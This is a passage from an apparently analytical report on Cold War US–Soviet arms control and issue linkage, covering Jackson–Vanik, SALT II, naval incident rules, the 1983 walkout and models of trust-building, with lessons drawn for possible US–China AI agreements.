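B could try to rescue the larger package by compensating A. The compensation would have to be worth at least 8 to A, so offering it makes sense only if Z is worth more than 8 to B (assuming that B loses as much from the compensation as A gains). Otherwise B has to drop Z, or both countries lose the 2 they could have had. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) describes how adding an issue can create room for an agreement or destroy it. An added issue can also simply shift the gains towards the stronger side. Sebenius warns that extra issues bring complexity and unforeseen connections, so negotiators may not know which effect an added issue will have.

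The missile agreements resemble X and Y. Moscow had wanted a separate treaty on missile defences, where it feared American technology, while Washington wanted to stop the growth of Soviet offensive forces. In May 1971 they agreed to negotiate the two together. A settlement in Vietnam was more like Z. Moscow would have had to sacrifice a great deal to force an ally to give up a war that ally was determined to win, and doing so might have been impossible.

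Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), helps to explain why the first combination was more natural. He distinguished tactical linkage, in which a government joins unrelated issues to extract a concession, from substantive linkage, in which the parties join issues because they understand them to be connected. Offensive and defensive missiles are connected because the number of missiles a country thinks it needs depends on the defences it faces. Missile numbers had no such connection to the government of South Vietnam. Haas expected tactical linkages to be less stable, because a party with no other reason to keep the issues together will separate them when it can.

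Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) distinguishes linkages that work because both sides prefer the joint outcome from those in which one side has to threaten to act against its own immediate interest. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it. Nixon's linkage depended on this kind of threat, but he wanted limits on Soviet missiles for their own sake. Refusing to negotiate would have hurt the United States as well, so Moscow could reasonably expect him to give way. Sebenius notes that Stein modelled only two parties with two choices each, which leaves out bargains in which a third party, such as a legislature, has demands of its own.

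### The price of depending on calm

A package that both sides want to sign can still be fragile. Suppose each of three issues has an 80 per cent chance of staying calm in a given year, independently of the others. An agreement that needs calm only on its own issue has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year. If either party will abandon it over trouble on any of the three, the chance is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). After three years, the first agreement has a 51 per cent chance of still being in force, and the second has a 13 per cent chance.

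Real crises tend to coincide, which makes the added risk smaller. If the three issues always became tense together, linking them would add no risk. Linkage might also make crises less likely by giving both governments more to lose, as Kissinger argued in 1975. To offset the extra risk in this example, it would have to raise the chance of calm on each issue from 0.8 to about 0.93, preventing nearly two-thirds of the crises. The Soviet record in Egypt and Vietnam makes an effect of that size hard to believe. An AI agreement that depended on calm over Taiwan and trade would carry the same kind of risk, and its supporters would have to show that it made those disputes much rarer.

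### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

While Nixon was relaxing his own conditions, Congress began adding new ones. In August 1972 the Soviet government started charging people who wanted to emigrate for their higher education. Pregelj (2005) explains in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* that the fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews hoping to move to Israel or the United States. In October Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed a law that would deny American government credits and "most-favoured-nation" status (the ordinary tariffs that most countries paid) to communist countries that restricted emigration. The same month, Nixon's administration signed a trade agreement that promised Moscow this status without any condition on emigration.

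In *The Detente Dilemma*, an excerpt from his memoirs printed in Time, Kissinger complained that critics who had called linkage a relic of the Cold War now "went us one better" by tying trade to the Soviet Union's treatment of its own citizens as well as to its foreign policy. He preferred to raise emigration privately, so that Moscow could give way without appearing to yield to pressure.

Under this threat, Moscow stopped collecting the fees before the end of 1972. Jackson and his allies kept up the pressure because the Soviet authorities could still refuse people permission to leave. Congress thus became a third party to the negotiation, and Kissinger had to find terms that satisfied both Jackson and the Soviet leadership. He and Jackson exchanged letters setting out the terms on 18 October 1974. Kissinger described Soviet practice as he understood it, and Jackson named 60,000 visas a year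 as a minimum standard. Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had made any such commitment.

The Soviet news agency TASS made Gromyko's letter public on 18 December. Kissinger was having breakfast with Dobrynin at the time. Dobrynin (1975) writes in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* that an agitated official ran into the room with the text. Congress passed the amendment two days later as part of the Trade Act. The amendment let the president waive the restrictions for an initial 18 months if he had received assurances about emigration. President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August 1974, signed the act on 3 January 1975.

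Moscow refused the terms within a week. Kissinger announced on 14 January that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force, because it considered the new law both a breach of that agreement and interference in its domestic affairs. A separate law had also limited new American credits to about $300 million. Kissinger thought that Soviet leaders had decided the gains were too small to justify the intrusion. In the terms of the earlier example, Congress had reduced the value of the package to Moscow while adding a demand that was hard for Moscow to accept.

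The refusal also hurt the United States. Under an earlier settlement, Soviet repayments for American aid in the Second World War depended on the new trade status, so Moscow could now stop paying. But neither government extended the quarrel to nuclear weapons. Kissinger said détente would continue, and the two governments kept negotiating SALT II, the planned successor to SALT I.

Jackson blamed Moscow and objected to Ford's offer to revise the law, which he thought would reward a Soviet "breach of good faith" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*). Kissinger said in a speech that Congress was to blame because its open linkage of trade to emigration had sharply reduced emigration and deprived Washington of economic influence, while other industrial countries had supplied credit and technology instead (Jewish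 Telegraphic Agency, *Kissinger*).

The emigration figures do not fully support either of them. The figures below for 1970 to 1973 come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Aliya Figures*, which counts people who went to Israel. Those for 1974 and 1975 come from the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, a US government summary, and the later ones from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The three sources do not count in exactly the same way, but the differences are small compared with the year-to-year changes.

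| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 982 | SALT talks under way |
| 1971 | 12,687 | Berlin agreement |
| 1972 | 32,000 | SALT I; education fees; Jackson and Vanik's proposal |
| 1973 | 34,750 | Fees no longer collected |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Jackson and Kissinger exchange letters |
| 1975 | 13,789 | Amendment in force; Moscow refuses its terms |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
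| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II signed |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | Soviet forces in Afghanistan |

Emigration had begun to rise steeply before Jackson proposed his amendment, which supports Kissinger's claim that private diplomacy worked. The law cannot have caused the fall in 1974, because it had not yet taken effect, although Moscow may have been reacting to the debate in Congress. The peak in 1979 counts against Kissinger, because emigration should not have reached a record with the amendment in force if the amendment was the main obstacle. Supporters of the amendment credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of people, but they have to explain why emigration then fell by more than half under the same law.

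Emigration seems to have followed the general state of US–Soviet relations more closely than it followed the amendment. Soviet leaders may have been using exit visas as a reward of their own, issuing more when they hoped for trade or an arms treaty and fewer when those hopes faded. The clearest success for Jackson's linkage was the end of the education fees in 1972, when Congress had only threatened to act, the demand was specific, and Moscow could meet it without publicly accepting any terms.

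The amendment also proved difficult to remove. It applied to China too, so China's trade status came up for renewal every year until 2002. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the House of Representatives voted three times to end that status, but the Senate never agreed. Pregelj lists the objections that members of Congress raised over the years, including the trade deficit, the spread of weapons and China's exchange rate, none of which concerned emigration. Russia met the emigration test in 1994 but remained subject to the law until 2012. Given this history, if a president offered to relax chip controls in exchange for commitments on AI safety, Beijing would have reason to worry that Congress could add conditions after China had agreed.

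## The collapse of détente and the shelving of SALT II, 1975–1987

SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, also stalled in the Senate. The treaty was already short of votes when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. Carter then asked the Senate to put off its vote, which never took place. Both countries still stayed within most of the treaty's limits until 1986, through several of the most hostile years of the Cold War. This record weakens the common argument that SALT II shows arms control cannot outlast détente.

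### What the treaty limited

Unlike SALT I, SALT II covered bombers and set equal totals for both sides. President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. Carter wanted much deeper cuts. He announced his proposals in March 1977, before Moscow had seen them, and Soviet leaders rejected them. According to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos 1996), the treaty that emerged two years later resembled the one Carter had inherited.

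The treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets an overall limit and three narrower limits within it.

| What counted towards the limit | Maximum for each country |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 |
| Launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
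| Launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1,200 |
| Launchers on land for such missiles | 820 |

A country that built all 1,200 of the permitted multiple-warhead missile launchers could therefore also have 120 bombers with cruise missiles. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile and allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. Each country would check the other's compliance from a distance, as under SALT I. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would discuss suspected breaches. The treaty was to expire at the end of 1985.

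When SALT II was signed, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. To reach the treaty's lower ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 and the United States only about 30, many of them old bombers already in storage.

### Angola and the Ogaden

Détente was losing support in Washington well before SALT II was ready. In 1975 Portugal withdrew from Angola, where three armed movements were fighting for power. The United States and South Africa supported two of them, but Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped the third win. Kissinger still went to Moscow for arms talks in January 1976, but by March Ford, under attack from Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, had stopped using the word "détente". Angola contributed to the delay of SALT II, but Kissinger admitted, as Oyos notes, that disagreement inside the Ford administration had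 also held it up.

In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region of Ethiopia. Moscow had armed Somalia but switched its support to Ethiopia, flying in weapons and helping bring in more than 10,000 Cuban troops. By March 1978 the Cubans had driven the Somali army out. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted to send an aircraft carrier to the area and publicly warned that Soviet conduct would complicate the arms talks. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed linking the two. Carter suspended separate talks on naval forces in the Indian Ocean but kept negotiating SALT II.

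Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay "buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He meant that a weak American response there had encouraged further Soviet interventions, which destroyed public support for the treaty. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) collects polls that fit this explanation poorly. In April 1979, a year after the Ogaden war, 72 per cent of Americans told NBC News and the Associated Press that they favoured the treaty. Support fell to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. Senators may have taken Africa more seriously than the public did, but the steep fall in public support came too late for the Ogaden to be its main cause.

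Moscow practised linkage too. When Carter announced in December 1978 that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China, the Soviets showed their displeasure by delaying the summit where the leaders were to sign SALT II. Oyos estimates that this set the treaty back three or four months. Without the delay, the Senate could have begun its hearings in the spring, when support was much higher, and might have finished before the presidential campaign. Moscow wanted the treaty, so it probably hurt its own interests more than it hurt relations between Washington and Beijing.

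### The Senate before Afghanistan

Approval required 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 could block the treaty. Alan Cranston, the Democrats' chief vote-counter, polled his colleagues before the signing and predicted "very tough sledding", according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*.

The row over Cuba made his task harder. At the end of August 1979 Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. Church supported the treaty but faced a difficult re-election in Idaho, and he said the Senate would not approve SALT II while the brigade remained. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980) records a closed hearing on the brigade on 10 September. American officials then worked out that Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s, and that Washington had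 known of them at the time but lost track of them. The brigade stayed, and the dispute delayed the Senate's work on the treaty by several weeks.

The treaty's prospects recovered somewhat in the autumn. In late October it survived what looked like its last serious test in the Foreign Relations Committee and won the support of the majority leader, Robert Byrd, as Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. The committee approved it in November by nine votes to six. But on 20 December, a few days before the invasion, ten of the Armed Services Committee's 17 members endorsed a report that the treaty "is not in the national security interests of the United States" (quoted by the National Archives), and the other seven abstained.

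An arms control group and an opponent of SALT II made surprisingly similar estimates of its support in the full Senate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in its 1979 newsletter *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II*, expected the administration to find about 53 firm votes against amendments that would force it to renegotiate. Edward Rowny, a retired general who campaigned against the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 supporters. They disagreed about whether Carter could win the dozen or so votes he still needed. FAS thought he could do so by accepting a few changes that Moscow could tolerate, and concluded that the treaty would probably pass. Rowny thought it had been "dead in the water" for months.

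*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) supports neither of them fully. Informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by The New York Times, had found a serious possibility that SALT II would be defeated even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. The polls did not show that defeat was certain, so Oyos's verdict of "too close to call" seems about right.

### The treaty's own problems

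The most technical objection to the treaty concerned verification. The Iranian revolution in early 1979 cost the United States two listening posts that had collected signals from Soviet missile tests. Without them it was harder to tell whether a new missile violated the treaty, which persuaded Senator John Glenn, a Democrat, to vote against it in committee. However, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that SALT II would make monitoring easier, because without it Moscow would be free to conceal far more. A White House statement available from the American Presidency Project emphasized this finding. The loss of the posts justified paying for replacements, but it was a weak reason to reject the treaty, since the United States would have to watch Soviet missiles with or without it.

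The missile balance was a more serious problem. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large land-based missiles, while the United States had nothing comparable. Critics such as Senator Jackson feared that these missiles, with several accurate warheads each, could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Public opinion was also moving away from equality. In the surveys that Platt cites, a plurality of Americans in July 1978 wanted forces as strong as the Soviet Union's but no stronger. By October 1979, 43 per cent wanted equality and 49 per cent wanted superiority, which Moscow would not have accepted in any treaty.

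Some supporters of disarmament disliked SALT II for the opposite reason. Senator George McGovern complained that both countries would more than triple their warheads over the life of the SALT process, and that they were "ending up with SALT without detente". He would vote for the treaty only if there was a commitment to pursue real reductions in the next round. Platt blames much of this disappointment on the administration, which had presented the treaty as a modest step towards something better, drawing attention to its faults and giving voters little reason to care about it.

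On 2 December The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported that the debate would slip into January, partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran, and that both sides expected further delay to help the treaty's opponents. Senators would then debate the treaty during the presidential primaries, and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, was running for president on his opposition to it.

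The best evidence that the treaty still had a chance comes from the uncommitted senators. Sam Nunn, a Democrat influential on defence, said his support depended on higher military spending. In December, 19 senators wrote to Carter with serious concerns about the treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official papers on SALT II describes the administration's efforts to answer them. Carter's reply of 17 December, in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), began by welcoming their praise for his five-year defence programme. If a larger defence budget could win the missing votes, Carter didn't need any concession from Moscow to get them.

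### After the invasion

Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the Senate debate on SALT II. The American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980) says Carter still thought the treaty was in the national interest, but that the invasion had made debate "inappropriate at this time". The treaty remained on the Senate's calendar. Carter also restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, telling Congress in *Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union* (1980) that the invasion had put Soviet aircraft within range of the Persian Gulf's oil.

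Baker told reporters that the administration, which had always opposed tying the treaty to Soviet conduct, had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Senator Gary Hart, a supporter, thought Carter had simply concluded that he lacked the votes, and Reagan said that Afghanistan had given Carter a convenient way to escape defeat. Hart's explanation fits Carter's behaviour best, because a president who wanted to punish Moscow by abandoning the treaty would probably not have kept praising it. In June Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor, was still saying that the treaty had lost the votes it needed because of the invasion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After Vance speech; Senate still doesn't savor SALT treaty*.

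The invasion therefore ended the treaty's already doubtful chances in the Senate. This supports the view that cooperation is easier when relations are good, and shows how a democracy can impose linkage even when its president opposes it. But it is poor evidence that cooperation requires détente, because a treaty with so many problems might have failed even without a crisis.

The troubles of SALT II may also have made the invasion of Afghanistan somewhat more likely. On 12 December, when the treaty already looked weak, NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. A few senior Soviet leaders approved the intervention the same day. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who had worked on SALT I, argues in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that Moscow thought it had little left to lose in its relations with Washington. If he is right, the incentive for restraint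 that Kissinger had described in 1975 had weakened.

### Seven years inside an unratified treaty

Reagan campaigned against SALT II but kept to its terms after he became president in January 1981. The Office of the Historian's *252. Editorial Note* records that Carter had urged him to do so at a meeting in November 1980. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that Carter and Reagan both agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement. In 1985 Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a treaty limit.

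The United States ended the arrangement a year after the treaty had been due to expire. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the limits no longer bound American decisions, and in November the Air Force equipped its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, putting the country over the ceiling of 1,320. Reagan's reasons included Soviet violations, such as testing what Washington considered a second new type of land-based missile and encoding the radio signals from missile tests. In October 1987 most senators, including eight Republicans, supported a proposal to return to the limits. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the proposal's supporters conceded some Soviet violations but saw no evidence that Moscow had exceeded the limits on launchers of intercontinental missiles.

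The United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint for seven years with no treaty in force and very poor relations, which is strong evidence that verified limits can survive without détente. But compliance required little change to either country's plans. Most of the American weapons that would have broken the ceilings were not ready until the mid-1980s, and Washington gave up the limits soon after they began to interfere with its plans. The Soviet Union never made the cut of about 250 launchers and bombers that the treaty would have required. Both countries kept the parts that resembled what they would have done anyway, and gained some protection against a rapid buildup by the other side.

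### The navies keep meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the clearest case of cooperation that continued through the collapse of détente. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships often crowded, shadowed and threatened each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated rules of conduct, and their representatives signed them in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT I was signed.

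The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Ships also had to signal their intentions and give notice of dangerous exercises. Complaints went through naval attachés, usually without publicity. Once a year, a delegation of officers travelled to the other capital to review the past year's incidents.

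These reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and after September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. The reviews came closest to breaking off in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. A quarrel about how much hospitality the Pentagon should offer its Soviet guests delayed that year's review.

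Several features protected the agreement. It didn't limit the size of either fleet, so neither side had to worry much about relative gains. It didn't need a Senate vote. The naval officers who ran it were the people most likely to suffer from a collision. The meetings alone do not prove that the rules worked, though American naval officials credited the rules with a fall in serious incidents. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 has a similar purpose, but an AI system's attack on a computer network may leave both governments unsure of what happened, whereas sailors can usually see which ship rammed the other.

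### The walkout of 1983

Talks on medium-range missiles in Europe opened in Geneva in November 1981, and talks on strategic weapons followed in June 1982. Both took place during the war in Afghanistan and American sanctions over martial law in Poland, but they ended because of a dispute about missiles. In November 1983 the West German parliament confirmed that it would accept new American missiles under NATO's 1979 decision. The first arrived, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the medium-range talks. In December the Soviet Union refused to set a date for resuming the strategic talks.

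The walkout did not stop NATO from deploying its missiles, and it left Moscow without a forum in which to bargain over them. Moscow also had a new reason to talk, because Reagan had announced a research programme on space-based missile defence in March 1983. The two foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to start negotiating again, before any general thaw and before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader on 11 March. Negotiators met in Geneva the next day. Even during the break, in July 1984, the two governments had agreed to improve the hotline so that it could carry maps and other images.

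### What stopped and what continued

The table sorts the record from 1979 to 1987 by the five levels of cooperation. Scientific exchanges are the closest equivalent to the third level, sharing AI testing methods.

| Level | Stopped or stalled | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | No summit from June 1979 to November 1985; missile talks broken off from late 1983 to March 1985 | Standing Consultative Commission; preliminary missile talks in October 1980 |
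| 2. Channel for warnings | A delay to the 1985 naval review | Hotline, improved from 1984; Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| 3. Exchange of methods | Agreements on science, energy and space, which Washington let lapse in 1982 | Some work on health and the environment |
| 4. Matching commitments without inspection | No major new ones | A limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, signed in 1974 and still unratified |
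| 5. Verified limits | No new ones before December 1987; the reductions in SALT II | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; the ceilings in SALT II until 1986 |

The most visible talks were among the first things to stop, while verified limits on missile defence remained in force throughout, so the table does not show cooperation becoming more fragile at each higher level. Whether an arrangement already existed mattered more than its level. A government that left an existing limit had to take the blame and accept that its rival would be free to build as well, but blocking a new limit required only 34 senators or one side's refusal to send a delegation.

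Washington and Beijing have no verified limits on AI, so they would have to create them during a period of rivalry. This makes the long survival of the SALT II ceilings a less reassuring precedent than it seems. Warning channels look more promising, because those between Washington and Moscow survived and even improved when relations were at their worst.

### Why détente failed

Historians disagree about whether firmer linkage could have saved détente. Brzezinski argued in his memoirs, *Power and Principle* (1983), that it could. He thought Soviet leaders had treated détente as permission to expand in poorer countries, and that an early, forceful response in the Horn of Africa would have shown them that it was not.

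Garthoff blamed both governments for the collapse of détente. In 1972 they had signed a statement of principles that rejected efforts to gain "unilateral advantage", but each held the other to a stricter standard than itself. Moscow sent arms to Angola and Ethiopia, while Washington worked to exclude Moscow from Middle Eastern diplomacy and used its new ties with China to pressure the Soviets. Garthoff saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a defensive attempt to keep a communist neighbour from breaking with Moscow, whereas Brzezinski saw it as a threat to the Persian Gulf. Soviet records released since the Cold War mostly support Garthoff's view of the invasion, showing that Soviet leaders feared the Afghan ruler, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the United States.

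Odd Arne Westad's *The Global Cold War* (2005) gives more weight to ideology. Each superpower believed that its own system was the future of Africa and Asia, so neither was likely to stop intervening there for the sake of an arms treaty. Oyos similarly concludes that linkage brought few identifiable benefits and mainly slowed the negotiations, because both governments valued other interests more than SALT II and assumed that arms control would continue regardless.

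The historian Sergey Radchenko emphasises status. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, he said that Soviet leaders lacked sources of legitimacy at home and wanted the United States to recognise them as equals. When Nixon declared in Beijing in 1972 that the future of the world lay in American and Chinese hands, Brezhnev complained to Kissinger that it was supposed to lie in American and Soviet ones. A treaty with equal ceilings offered the recognition Brezhnev wanted, but so did the ability to send an army to Africa, as the United States could. This may be why Moscow would not give up that ability to protect the treaty.

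## Whether small agreements build trust: ideas and evidence, 1943–1991

American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting nearly every year through the hostility of the early 1980s, but their meetings did not make the two governments friendlier. This counts against the idea that modest technical cooperation between rivals leads to a general thaw. The idea matters for AI because everything Washington and Beijing have discussed so far is modest. If talks on testing methods gradually built trust, they would help bring about a détente, so the two governments would not need one before starting.

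### Agencies, gestures and experts

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist working in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He doubted that states would surrender their sovereignty to a world government all at once. Instead, he wanted them to set up an international agency for each job, such as running railways or shipping, and staff it with specialists. As people came to depend on these services, they would have more to lose from a war, and governments would get used to working together. Political scientists call this theory functionalism.

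The French journal article *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* criticises Mitrany for putting too much faith in common needs and implying that debates among experts can resolve political conflicts. The smallpox campaign supports this criticism, because it met a common need very well but did not end the Soviet weapons programme or prevent the collapse of détente.

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas tried to explain how cooperation might spread from one field to another. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours had pooled control of those industries. The common market in coal worked badly if each country's railways charged more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so the members came under pressure to coordinate transport too. Haas called this spillover, and thought it happened only if companies,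 unions and political parties saw a benefit in further integration and pressed for it. The six members were already on the same side in the Cold War. Soviet companies and trade unions could not lobby Moscow for closer ties with the United States, so Haas's mechanism gives little reason to expect spillover between rivals.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one of two rival governments start to reverse the arms race by making unilateral concessions. According to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, the government would announce a small conciliatory move in advance, make it without waiting for a deal, and follow it with a larger one if the other side reciprocated. Osgood wanted the government to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so that a rival who took advantage of an early move could do little damage.

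Later writers paid more attention to the people who carry ideas between countries. In a 1992 article, Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control to a group of American strategists who won over the Kennedy administration and then argued their case to Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which rested on that argument. Soviet fear of American technology also helps to explain the change, so the evidence for Adler's theory is suggestive at best.

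Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the scientists and doctors who took disarmament proposals to Moscow. The centralised Soviet system made it hard for them to reach the leadership, but once a leader was receptive, their ideas could become policy quickly. In this account, experts give a leader better options, a much smaller role than Mitrany expected them to play.

### When is it worth trusting a rival?

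The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled the logic of small steps mathematically, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy government prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it, while an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat whatever the other side does. Neither government knows which kind the other is. Kydd defines trust as a government's estimate of the probability that the other is trustworthy.

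Suppose a trustworthy government is considering an agreement. It values the outcome at 4 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it exploits the other side, 0 if neither cooperates, and −6 if the other side exploits it. Let p be the chance that the other side is trustworthy and will cooperate.

- Cooperating is worth 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6.
- Refusing is worth 2p.

Cooperating is worthwhile only if 10p − 6 is at least 2p, that is, if p is at least 0.75. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will refuse, even if both sides are trustworthy. If the two sides instead choose a more limited agreement, in which the victim of cheating would lose only 1, cooperating is worth 5p − 1 and the threshold falls to one third. The same government would then cooperate.

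This is why cautious governments like small first steps. But an untrustworthy government can take them too, behaving well while little is at stake and cheating on something larger later. Suppose the original payoffs apply and an untrustworthy government values exploitation at 4 and mutual cooperation at 2. Each side sees a 50% chance that the other is trustworthy, so neither would sign the main agreement immediately. They first try a smaller version and move on to the main one only if both cooperate. The table gives each government's expected payoff over both stages, assuming that trustworthy opponents cooperate in the trial and untrustworthy ones cheat.

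| Size of the trial, as a share of the main agreement | Trustworthy government: cooperates / cheats in the trial | Untrustworthy government: cooperates / cheats in the trial | What good conduct proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.75 / 0.25 | 1.5 / 0.5 | Little, as both kinds gain by cooperating |
| Three quarters | 1.25 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 1.5 | A lot, as only a trustworthy government gains |
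| One and a half times | 0.5 / 1.5 | −1 / 3 | Nothing, as neither kind would risk it |

In this example, a trial separates the two kinds of government if it is between half the size of the main agreement and its full size. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) gives the general condition that trustworthy governments must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He later concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however deep the distrust, though greater distrust calls for a smaller one. Greater distrust also narrows the range of suitable sizes. If each side in the example gave the other only a one-in-ten chance of being trustworthy, the trial would have to be between about 7.1 and 7.7 per cent of the main agreement, a range too narrow for any diplomat to judge.

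In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round version for small sums of money. The players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was trustworthy. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When it was worth twice as much, the figure was nearly 85 per cent, but fewer people took the risk. As Kydd predicted, pairs of trustworthy players did best with stakes in between.

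The students still cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one in three, between 60 and 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with first-round stakes in the middle of the range. Governments might cooperate more than students because they can talk to each other and have intelligence services, or less because an official who trusts the wrong rival has far more to lose than a student risking a dollar.

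Exchanging methods for testing AI models looks like the quarter-sized trial. A government that meant to race ahead in secret could take part without giving up much, so its participation would be weak evidence of its intentions.

### Kennedy's speech and the autumn that followed

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated the following months as a trial of the method Osgood had proposed. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers.

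The two governments agreed on the hotline within ten days of the speech, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard-based website. They later announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, as well as modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe, without negotiating the details. Negotiators finished the test ban on 25 July, and the ban helped open the way to the NPT, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

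The speech did not cause all of this. Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, and Kennedy announced in the speech that he and Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Both leaders were still reacting to the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's gesture may still have made the talks quicker and friendlier.

Most of the gestures also required little sacrifice, like the test ban, which still allowed underground tests, so an untrustworthy Soviet government could have made them as easily as a trustworthy one. The exchange slowed in the autumn, partly because West Germany and members of Congress were uneasy about it. Within two years American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. Etzioni's case therefore supports the idea that unilateral steps can help countries reach an agreement, but gives little reason to hope for a lasting thaw.

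A much larger exchange took place in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most overseas bases and from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty or asked for inspections. But the Cold War was practically over by then, so the two governments already had some trust in each other, and both feared that a disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of its weapons.

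### Spacecraft, seismometers and nuclear locks

The joint space flight of July 1975 is the best-known example of technical cooperation during détente. Nixon and Kosygin had agreed to it at the Moscow summit of May 1972, so the flight was a result of détente rather than its cause. American and Soviet engineers spent three years on the project, designing a docking mechanism that worked the same way on both craft and an airlock between the American Apollo, which held low-pressure oxygen, and the Soviet Soyuz, which held ordinary air. The crews shook hands in orbit and visited each other's ships over two days.

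Cuban troops were fighting in Angola before the end of the year, and plans for another joint mission lapsed as relations worsened. Apollo–Soyuz did nothing noticeable to prevent this. The engineering lasted better, and when the American shuttle Atlantis docked with the Russian space station Mir in 1995, it used a mechanism derived from the 1975 design.

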